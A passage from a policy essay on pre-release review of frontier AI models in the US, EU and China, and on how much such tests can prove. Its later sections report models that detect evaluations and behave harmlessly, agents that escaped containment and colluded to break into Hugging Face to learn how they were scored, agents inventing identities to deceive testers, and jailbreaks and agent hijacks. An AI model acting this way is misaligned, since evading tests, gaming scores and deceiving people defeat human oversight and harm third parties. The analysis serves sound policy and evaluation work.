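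Goodman wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, which is reasonable if they can meet it. Colossus could prove that its model scored below agreed limits on tests of dangerous skills, or that a team of experts failed to get past its safeguards in three weeks, but it could never prove that no one will find a harmful use for the model.

Drugs also change less than AI models do. A pill that the FDA approves in May has the same ingredients in December, but Colossus may update its model several times in that time. Even without an update, someone can publish a new jailbreak that makes the model more dangerous overnight. An approval should therefore cover a particular version with particular safeguards, and lapse when either changes significantly. OpenAI's plan includes thresholds for re-evaluating new versions and would test the safeguards along with the model. Reviewers should test an open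 model like Commons's without safeguards, since users can remove them.

The biggest difference between drugs and frontier models is how testers can measure harm. In a drug trial, researchers give some patients the drug and others a placebo or an existing treatment, then count what happens to each group. Testers can do something similar with a hiring program by giving it pairs of invented applications. But they can't give Colossus's model to half the country and count the attacks on power companies, so they have to measure what the model can do and estimate how people would use it. The drug comparison therefore suits many of the high-risk systems NTIA had in mind better than it suits frontier models and catastrophes.

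Drug regulators also keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford has cautioned that testing AI before release is important "but it is not enough", and has urged lawmakers to add a similar system for reporting harm. The FRONTIER Act has one for serious incidents, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't.

Amodei prefers the comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. This comparison has some of the same problems, but it is a better guide to what should happen after release, because aviation regulators can ground a type of aircraft when they discover a fault. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work in much the same way for AI models.

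### Delay

The Secure AI Act would allow 21 days for review, and Hassabis proposes up to 30. Drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States and Europe, according to Amodei. An AI model would be out of date by the time it went on sale if its review took that long. Much of the time for drugs is spent on human trials, and nobody is proposing anything similar for AI.

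A more realistic worry is that a short review would become a long one. Sexton, who supports compulsory review, concedes that frontier models come out every few months, while agencies such as the FDA can take years, or even decades under rules that are too strict. The memo cites a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years before the FDA approved it in 2026. Delay can also reduce safety, because a model that is good at hacking helps defenders find flaws. Sexton would give trusted defenders access first, which would partly solve this problem.

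CAISI is also too small for the job. Its budget is $15 million a year, according to Sexton, and Colossus spends that much on AI about every four and a half hours. Sexton wants CAISI to have at least $100 million.

OpenAI proposes a legal deadline for CAISI's reviews. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would prevent endless delays, but it would also allow companies to release unexamined models whenever CAISI was busy. If four companies submitted models in the same month, one or two of the models, possibly the dangerous ones, might get almost no review.

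A compromise would allow release at the deadline unless the reviewers had described a specific, serious problem in writing. They could then hold the model for about two more weeks. In the example, the September 24 jailbreak would justify an extension, but a shortage of testers would not. Congress would still have to pay for enough testers, because an overworked agency wouldn't find the problems that justify a delay.

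A separate objection is that detailed rules come too early. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about a new technology, and its effects may not be clear until it is too late to control them easily. Amodei thinks both points were good reasons to wait in 2023 and 2024. They are much weaker reasons to delay testing for hacking skills, now that models have those skills. They still apply somewhat to loss of control, because the tests for it are less settled. It would therefore make sense to start by blocking models only for the dangers that testers can measure best.

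### Protection for the companies already in the lead

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated review. Axios noted that startups and open-source developers would find it much harder, and that critics fear safety rules could entrench the largest companies. There is reason to be suspicious when companies ask for a regulation that would apply to them.

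The usual reply is to exempt small firms. Anthropic's proposal would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, and only to models above a computing threshold. This would protect most startups but also exempt Lockpick, the small company whose model is about as good at hacking as Colossus's.

Making the review cheap and fast for small firms would be better than exempting them completely. The government could pay for their tests and examine their models first. Waiting would probably hurt them most. A month's delay would be a nuisance for Colossus, but it could bankrupt Lockpick if the company had only two months of money left.

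The rules should also keep large developers from designing the tests to suit themselves. The board that would define covered models under the Secure AI Act would include experts who work with AI developers. Members would have to disclose their financial ties and stay out of votes that would directly benefit them or their employers. That helps, but a member who works for a large developer could still argue for tests that are easy for their employer and expensive for smaller rivals, as long as the benefit was indirect.

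### Losing ground to China

The White House has warned that heavy regulation could slow American companies and help China, according to Biometric Update. How much a review would slow them depends on what they can do while they wait. Under the Secure AI Act, Colossus could use its new model internally during the 21 days and continue training the next one. Each model would reach customers three weeks later, but the delays wouldn't add up from one model to the next. If Chinese developers were six months behind, the United States would keep most of its lead in products and all of its lead in research.

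An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could do more damage because it could stop development as well as release. But the bill also allows the Secretary to suspend only the release or only the dangerous uses, and a Secretary worried about competition could do that instead.

Compulsory review could also make it easier for China to steal American models. The Secure AI Act requires developers to hand over the weights themselves, so a spy who broke into the NSA's facility could take several of the best models at once. Testing each model on its developer's own secure computers would reduce this risk, but the developer might then be able to watch the tests.

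Chinese developers could also release a model as dangerous as one that American officials had blocked. Hassabis's plan could eventually cover foreign companies that want to sell in the United States, but it wouldn't stop anyone from downloading an open Chinese model. If China was six months behind, blocking Colossus's model would give power companies and hospitals about six months to fix their systems. That delay could be well worth the lost sales, but only if the power companies and hospitals were told what to fix and had the money to do it.

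## Approval and filing before release in the European Union and China

None of the American proposals for compulsory review has become law, but the European Union and China both have laws on AI products that apply before release. The EU will require companies to show that high-risk AI systems meet its rules, though most companies will do the assessment themselves. In China, a company can't open its own new chatbot to the public until officials approve it.

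### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU has long used conformity assessment for toys, lifts and medical devices, and the AI Act extends it to high-risk AI. Suppose a company wants to sell a hiring program in France. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. *Meet the requirements.* The company looks for risks and reduces them, checks its training data for bias, makes the program keep logs, and gives recruiters a way to overrule it. It also tests the program's accuracy and security.
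2. *Write the technical file.* The file describes the program's purpose, design, training data, test results and known limits in enough detail for a regulator to check the company's work.
3. *Assess the program.* Under the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the company checks its own quality management system and compares the technical file with the Act's requirements. It also confirms that it built the program, and will monitor it after sale, in the way the file describes.
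4. *Sign the declaration.* The company takes legal responsibility for the claim that the program complies, and keeps the declaration for ten years.
5. *Add the CE mark.* These two letters tell buyers that a product meets EU rules. The company enters the program in the EU database and can start selling.

Nobody outside the company has to see the technical file before the program goes on sale. A regulator can demand the file later and order a bad program off the market, but a careless company could sell one for years before a regulator asks for it.

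The Act lists eight groups of sensitive uses. Companies assess themselves in seven of them, including hiring, education and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. The eighth is biometrics, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd or guesses people's emotions. A company can assess itself there too if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards, according to the German technology association VDE. The EU has officially recognised these technical standards as a way to meet its rules. A company that hasn't applied them needs a "notified body", an outside assessor that a member state has checked and designated. The notified body reads the technical file, examines the company's quality system and can run its own tests. It issues a certificate that lasts up to four years.

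The company pays for the assessment and can choose any notified body, so it can look for a lenient one, just as Colossus could look for a lenient auditor. If the software is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for the EU's own institutions, a public regulator assesses it instead.

AI inside products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the product's usual procedure, which often involves a notified body. If Midway, the invented firm whose model hospitals use to sort patients, sold its model for that purpose, the software could well count as a medical device and need outside approval. If Midway sold only a general chatbot and a hospital decided on its own to use it for emergency triage, the hospital would probably take on the maker's duties, including writing a technical file, which few hospitals could do for a model they didn't build.

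### Too few assessors and later dates

A shortage of notified bodies could delay the products that need them. Each member state must first appoint an authority to designate these bodies, and that authority must verify each applicant, according to *Notification*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states were late in appointing their authorities. Each designation also covers only certain types of AI system, which a new annex to the Act classifies by code (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A body designated only for medical scanners therefore can't assess face recognition systems to help clear a backlog.

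*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of procedure also affects the requirements assessors must meet. *Article 35* of the Act requires the European Commission to keep a public list of designated bodies. The list would be more useful to companies if it also gave each body's waiting time.

The company with the hiring program doesn't have to do any of this yet. The original Act would have applied to it from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved that date to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI inside regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The dates moved mainly because the harmonised standards were late, so companies would have had to comply without knowing in detail how. A program already on sale by the new date is generally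 exempt until its maker significantly changes its design, which gives companies a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible.

The Secure AI Act and the American executive order do not settle how to treat updates, but the EU has a good rule for them. According to VDE, the maker must assess a system again after a substantial modification, unless the maker planned and documented the change in advance. For example, a company could describe in its first technical file how it will retrain the hiring program every month and which tests each new version must pass. It would then need a new assessment only for substantial changes outside that plan.

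### General-purpose models in the EU

General-purpose models follow different rules and need no approval before release. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. All four invented developers would exceed the EU threshold, including Lockpick, which the American bill would not cover. Commons would get no exemption for its open weights, although it gets one under the White House framework.

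A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model isn't dangerous enough to be covered, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 also asks developers to send the Commission a safety report on each new model around the time of release. The Commission can object to the report, but the developer can release the model without waiting for a reply.

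The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Under the amended Act, which law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, it can:

- demand documents from a developer
- evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the model's ordinary interface or its source code
- require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
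- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

Colossus takes in about $20 billion a year, so it could owe about $600 million. That is a serious threat, but it takes effect only after a model is released. Colossus could launch a model on October 1 without asking anyone and learn in November that the Commission wants it withdrawn.

### The research exemption

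The Commission's power over a model that is still in the laboratory is less clear. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion puts the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models beyond the Act's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

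The Act's wording partly supports each side. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company has acted in the real world. But that exception seems to be about trials that a company plans, and nobody planned the break-ins. A better argument for the Commission is that the Act requires developers of the largest models to address systemic risks that may stem from "development", as well as from release and use. The duty to notify can also begin during training, and neither provision would have much effect if everything before release were exempt.

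I think the Commission has the stronger case for a model that its developer later sells in the EU, or for a break-in by a version already on sale, but a much weaker case for a model that never leaves the company. A document on IPEX, a website where the EU's parliaments share papers, lists the research exemptions among the topics of planned guidance, because consultations had shown a need for it. Guidance can explain how the Commission interprets the exemption, but a court could interpret it differently.

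### Filing a chatbot in China

China's rules apply to generative AI services for the public that have "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". The regulations don't define these phrases, but in practice they cover all public-facing AI services, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), a study of the Chinese and British systems.

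A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model only has to *register* it with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A company with its own model has to *file* it, which is much harder. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, described the process in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. For a start-up in Hangzhou with a new chatbot, it would go roughly like this:

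1. The start-up tests the chatbot itself. It sends in a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
2. It creates accounts so that the provincial CAC office, or a contractor, can question the chatbot.
3. If officials dislike the answers, the start-up retrains the chatbot and they try again. This can take several rounds.
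4. Once the national CAC is satisfied, the chatbot gets a filing number and can open to the public.

Some of the lawyers told Bit Wise that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said the offices only forward documents to Beijing. One lawyer said that "practice started first" and that formal rules might follow later.

A company that skips the filing risks a fine and the removal of its service, and in extreme cases its managers risk prosecution. Some app stores ask for a filing number before they list an app. The regulator also searches for offenders. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke its rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The bulletin's summary doesn't separate missing filings from other offences.

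### The question bank and the pass marks

The start-up's own tests follow a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to age discrimination and leaking trade secrets. The start-up writes at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out bad answers, plus 500 that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it shouldn't. It has to update all of them at least once a month.

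| What the tester checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
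| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |

The 90% requirement is stricter than it looks because it applies to the model's raw answers, before any separate filter cleans them up. The refusal tests are also well designed. The chatbot has to answer nearly all of a set of ordinary questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by training it to refuse anything about politics.

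The 90% pass mark is an average across all risks, which is its main weakness. The bank needs only 50 questions on ethnic hatred, so a random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would contain about 25. A chatbot could give hateful answers to all 25 and still score 97.5% if it passed every other question. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this. Officials might notice the problem when they question the chatbot themselves, but they don't publish their tests.

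Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the standard. They know the technology, but they also helped design the tests that they and their smaller competitors have to take, and each company writes its own test questions. In its introduction, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and change their models quickly.

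### Rights, hacking and politics

The EU and China focus on different risks. The EU's high-risk rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so assessing the hiring program should include checking whether it treats women fairly. Its rules for the largest general-purpose models address large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks. China's standard also covers discrimination, privacy and copyright, but its first group of risks, under the heading of "socialist core values", gets the most attention.

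The standard's minimum requirements give a rough idea of which risks it emphasizes. A company that wrote only the required number of questions for each risk would have 1,130, with 400 in that first group. The group isn't purely political, since it includes pornography, violence and terrorism as well as criticism of the state. The company also needs at least 200 blocked keywords for each risk in the group, twice as many as for each kind of discrimination. No keywords are required for privacy or trade secrets. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that officials trying out a chatbot would be concerned mainly with content.

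The Chinese standard requires a developer to look for hidden backdoors in its own model and flaws in its own code, but it doesn't test how well the model can hack into a bank. Lockpick could therefore pass if its chatbot gave acceptable answers about history and refused openly illegal requests. Officials could add a hacking test fairly easily, since they already have accounts on each chatbot before release, but they would need testers with very different skills.

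### How long companies wait

China has shown that a government can put many AI products through some check before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had 64 generative AI services on file in December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in China Daily. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 at the end of 2025. CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives 1,245 filed services on October 31, 2026, and another 955 registered apps and functions. CAC completed 133 filings in September and October, or more than two a day.

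Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab analysed more than 6,000 Chinese records for *China's AI Landscape* and found that review usually takes two to five months for a company's own model and two to three months for a service built on an existing one. Beijing officials have since said that one-on-one help for companies cut the city's average from four months to two (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

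These figures probably make the process look faster than it is, because an average of completed filings leaves out companies that are still trying. The government publishes only successful filings. In May 2024, a Chinese news site counted 305 models, of which about 45% had a filing. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to release them. Even if none of those 60 had filed, about 108 other models had no filing. Some of their makers may have been stuck in repeated rounds of retraining, and others may never have applied.

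Chinese companies mostly avoid repeating the two-to-five-month wait, which is long for a frontier model, because the records list families of models rather than versions. DeepSeek first appeared in the records in June 2024, and its R1 model came out the following January without an entry of its own. Under the national standard, companies are supposed to repeat their own assessment after an important update, and officials may keep in touch with a company after launch. But the public can't tell whether anyone outside DeepSeek examined R1 before its release.

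The wait therefore mostly affects newcomers. DeepSeek can improve a chatbot that is already on file, while a newcomer such as the Hangzhou start-up has to go several months without public users. If Congress adopted compulsory review and wanted to avoid this, it could give priority to a developer's first model and require at least a short test of major updates.

### Who stays out of the market

Some evidence suggests that China's rules keep products off the market, but each piece has another possible explanation. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes the late start of Chinese chatbots to heavy regulation. The first eight approved models reached the public in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT. However, the government issued the rules only that July, so companies had spent most of those months waiting for the rules rather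 than for approval. Chinese developers also needed time to catch up technically.

Foreign companies held only 0.5% of China's generative AI registrations in April 2025, or about 19 of 3,739, according to Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. Some foreign companies would have stayed away even without a filing requirement. OpenAI, for example, doesn't offer ChatGPT in China. Apple, however, wanted to offer its Apple Intelligence features there. It launched them in the United States in October 2024, but completed the Chinese filing for its tablets and laptops only in November 2026, according to a headline on the news site Yicai. Trade tensions and Apple's need for Chinese partners may explain part of the two-year delay.

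Bit Wise suggested that some Chinese companies might respond by selling to businesses, which face lighter rules, or by launching abroad first. Users abroad would then be the first to try the untested versions.

Local governments, however, pay companies to file. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, and one district of Shanghai raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000). For a small company, that could easily outweigh the cost of the paperwork. But it also means that local officials want more filings, which is an awkward incentive because local offices do part of the checking. The rewards probably also add some trivial products to the total.

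The EU can't offer any evidence on delay until its high-risk rules apply.

### Approval without a decision

The number of filings is a poor measure of how carefully regulators reviewed them. Pi and colleagues doubt that Chinese authorities can fully verify the detailed documents they receive. One lawyer told Bit Wise that CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering thorough reviews only for high-risk models. CAISI in the United States has completed far fewer evaluations, but testing a model for dangerous skills takes much more work than questioning a chatbot about history.

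The public can't judge the quality of China's checks from what CAC publishes. The agency releases lists of approved services as Word documents, with basic details such as the service's name, its company and its filing number. It doesn't publish the self-assessments or test results. A Chinese hospital could use the lists to confirm that a chatbot had a filing number, but not to find out how well it did on medical questions.

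Scholars disagree about whether this counts as licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who noted that lawyers saw many companies merely registering their assessments. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who thought officials had turned registration into something like a licence by refusing to accept filings until they were satisfied. Each description fits part of the system, because an app built on an approved model needs little more than registration, while a company with its own public chatbot effectively needs permission.

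Companies can't easily challenge officials who withhold that permission, because the officials don't have to issue a refusal. One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail. It adjusts the model and tries again for as long as officials keep asking for changes. The company has no written decision to appeal and no published test to prepare for, much like Anthropic under the June export controls. Requiring officials to give a written answer with reasons by a deadline would help a great deal, even if they often refused permission.

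China's system also became stricter without much change in the law. The 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in apps, let a company file up to ten working days after launching a service. The 2023 rules for generative AI refer to the same procedure. Yet officials began testing chatbots before launch and holding them back, and Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the mixture of paperwork, meetings and tests that followed. American courts would make a similar change harder, but only if a developer was willing to sue the agency that reviews its next model. Congress could reduce the risk by specifying in law which dangers can justify blocking a release, so that officials who begin by reviewing models for hacking risks can't later block them for the opinions they express.

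## How much a test before release can prove

Officials in Beijing or Washington who can hold back a model must decide mostly on test results. Suppose Colossus submits its next model, Colossus 8, and a licensed auditor certifies it. The auditor has checked one version of the model, with certain tools over certain weeks, and found that it met criteria set in advance. A hospital that sees the certificate will probably take it to mean Colossus 8 is safe, which is a much larger claim. How well the certificate supports that claim depends on how many dangerous models would have passed the same test.

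### A worked example

The numbers here are assumptions, because nobody knows the real figures. Developers submit 1,000 models, of which 50 (5%) are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

- Of the 50 dangerous models, 40 fail and 10 pass.
- Of the 950 safe models, 95 fail and 855 pass.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Then 865 models pass, and 10 of them, about 1.2%, are dangerous. If the test catches only 40% of the dangerous models, 30 of them pass along with the same 855 safe ones, and 3.4% of the models that pass are dangerous. That is not much lower than the 5% officials would have assumed without a test.

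In general, if *d* is the share of submitted models that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of safe models that set off a false alarm, then the chance that a model is dangerous after passing is

*d*(1 − *c*) / [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]

The table uses the same 10% false alarms throughout.

| Dangerous before the test | Test catches | Dangerous after passing | Dangerous after failing |
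|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1.2% | 30% |
| 5% | 40% | 3.4% | 17% |
| 20% | 80% | 5.3% | 67% |
| 20% | 40% | 14% | 50% |

Failing is stronger evidence than passing in every row. With the better test, a failure multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by eight, while a pass divides them by only 4.5. A failure counts for more because testers who see a model break into a practice network know that it can, but if it doesn't break in, they know only that it didn't during the test. Even a test with no false alarms would leave about a 1% chance that a passing model was dangerous, if it still missed one dangerous model in five.

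A very harsh test would reverse this. If it caught 99% of dangerous models and rejected half the safe ones, only about 0.1% of the models that passed would be dangerous. But it would block 475 safe models to stop 49 or 50 dangerous ones, and a government would be very unlikely to keep it for long.

If 20 frontier models pass in a year, each with an independent 1.2% risk of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 21%. With the weaker test, the chance is about 50%.

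### Models that recognise a test

The drop from 80% to 40% could easily happen without any change in the test. Suppose half of the dangerous models detect the test and behave harmlessly until it ends. A test that catches 80% of the others then catches only 40% of all dangerous models, and the testers see nothing wrong.

Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found a mild version of this in August 2026 when they gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models answered more cautiously, and reasoned longer and more critically, when the person asking seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, far too small to halve a test's catch rate. But the average can be small even if the effect is large on a few tasks, and those could be the ones that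 matter.

Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person they were talking to. The more worrying finding is that this is no longer visible in newer models, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. This weakens a method that had worked fairly well a year earlier. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it had another AI system read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this check helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not doing badly on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. The same check would be much less reassuring for a model that can recognise a test without mentioning it.

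METR raised the problem again that October in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It agreed that the risk from two Claude models was low, but thought some of Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident because models can notice when they are being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one of its weaknesses that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes. Cotra points out that when a model does well on a published measure of good behaviour, outsiders also can't easily tell whether training improved its behaviour or taught it to do well on that measure.

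Experts disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that testers need to sample what a model does when it doesn't expect to be observed. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, which makes review before release especially difficult, because the most natural thing to sample is the model's behaviour with real users, and it has none yet. Reviewers could partly get around this by sampling the developer's internal use of the model, if the developer lets them.

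### Rare behaviour and short tests

A model can also pass because testers ran it too few times to see a failure. If they see no failures in n runs, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a failure, for example, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. A model that customers use a million times a day could still fail almost 1,000 times a day at that rate.

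Some dangerous behaviour is much rarer than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, each a record of what a model did in one run, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a tester who did 5,000 similar runs would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an incident, and would need about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance. This is only a rough guide, because the incidents were not spread evenly. All of them came from tests built by one outside partner, who had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet.

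In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its search had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious. So a company with full access to its own records took about seven months to find one break-in. The NSA would have 21 days under the Secure AI Act, and the executive order allows up to 30 days.

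More computers can shorten some of this work, since a reviewer can run thousands of tests at once. They do less to speed up a skilled person who tries one way past a safeguard, thinks about why it failed, and tries another. Officials had evaluated Anthropic's Fable 5 before June 2026, yet another company found the jailbreak that led to the export controls.

### Harm before release

A test before release can't prevent harm that happens during the test. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was evaluating their cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were communicating, though OpenAI thought it had isolated them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

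A review just before launch would have come too late to help Hugging Face, whatever its result. OpenAI's response was much broader than a new test. It announced on August 18 that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

Government testers have the same problem. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents invented human identities to try to deceive people during a security evaluation. Testers often work on models without safeguards, which makes a leak from the test more dangerous. If Congress requires developers to hand models to the NSA or the Energy Department, it should also require someone to inspect those agencies' test facilities before the first model arrives.

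After working with developers, METR (2026) concluded in a June progress report that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. The July incident is a good argument for this approach, because an assessor who visited OpenAI in June could have examined how it contained its agents, whether or not any of them was close to release.

### Changes after the test

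A certificate describes the model that the auditor tested, but people may use the model in ways the auditor didn't try. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reported that the agents in the July incident were able to pursue goals together that they could not have achieved alone. Each agent might have passed if an auditor had tested it alone. Running many copies that could communicate would have been enough to make the model more dangerous, without retraining it.

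New tools can have a similar effect. Suppose the auditor tests Colossus 8 with a web browser and a program for writing code. Three months later, a customer connects it to software that scans networks for weaknesses and lets it work unattended for a week. The model's weights haven't changed, but its score on the auditor's hacking exercises might now be quite different. A careful auditor would therefore test the model with the best tools available and require a margin between its score and the level considered dangerous, because better tools will come out.

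Fine-tuning is hardest to account for when a model's weights are open. Suppose 300 groups download the Commons model and each independently has a 1% chance of making it dangerous. The chance that at least one of them does is then 95%. Before release, the auditor can fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks and report how well that worked, but what one team achieves in a few weeks is a poor guide to what hundreds of teams might do over several years.

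### Evidence that the developer supplies

Many tests of whether AI can work by itself have become too easy for the best models, so a high score no longer separates a strong model from an extremely strong one. Assessors sometimes have to rely on evidence other than tests. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

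METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a noticeable error in a sample of 16. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research.

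A developer's help can also make a test more informative. For the GPT-5 evaluation, METR gave OpenAI a list of questions meant to show whether the test results could be misleading, and reported that the answers increased its confidence. Asking the developer is a reasonable way to learn things that no outsider could measure in a few weeks, but a false or careless answer would have made METR too confident.

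*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that outside testers depend on companies for more than documents, because they also need data and computing power that private companies mostly control. Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes with their own computers and steady funding. These institutes could repeat a company's tests without asking it for computing time, although they would still need access to the model.

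Outside scrutiny at least makes developers look harder at their own records. Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts, and through them the fourth break-in, while collecting material to share with METR.

### METR's October 2026 review

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues of Anthropic's August risk report is the most useful recent example of what such evidence can support. They examined the section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer never intended.

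Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, that severe misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other controls would probably stop much of whatever remained. It concluded from these claims that the risk was low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that this was an increase from "very low" in the company's previous report.

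The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but their reasons differed from Anthropic's. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's safeguards and its success in training the models to behave well mattered much less to their judgment. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

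In the worked example, a method that wouldn't detect a higher risk corresponds to a test that catches few dangerous models. If a test catches 10% of dangerous models and also fails 10% of safe ones, then 5% of the models that pass are dangerous, the same share as before the test. A "low risk" result from such a method would be worthless on its own. Anthropic's methods are surely better than this, but the reviewers couldn't tell how much better.

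The reviewers' reason for agreeing, that the model can't do it, may also stop being true with the next model, or with the same model and better tools. A finding that the model wouldn't do it could hold for longer, but the report failed to establish that. A certificate based on Anthropic's August report should therefore have covered only the models in the report, and nobody should have extended it to a more capable successor because the company's safeguards hadn't changed.

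Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not test the models for the review and had not found signs of a hidden danger, so their doubts are about the strength of Anthropic's argument.

### Faults that government testers found

A test that provides only weak evidence that a model is safe can still provide very good evidence of its faults, and finding faults is the best reason to test before release. OpenAI described some examples in September 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May of that year, before OpenAI launched either ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and the company changed its products, policies and automated filters in response.

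CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but apparently found these flaws only after launch, so the case supports continued testing more than it supports a set review period before release.

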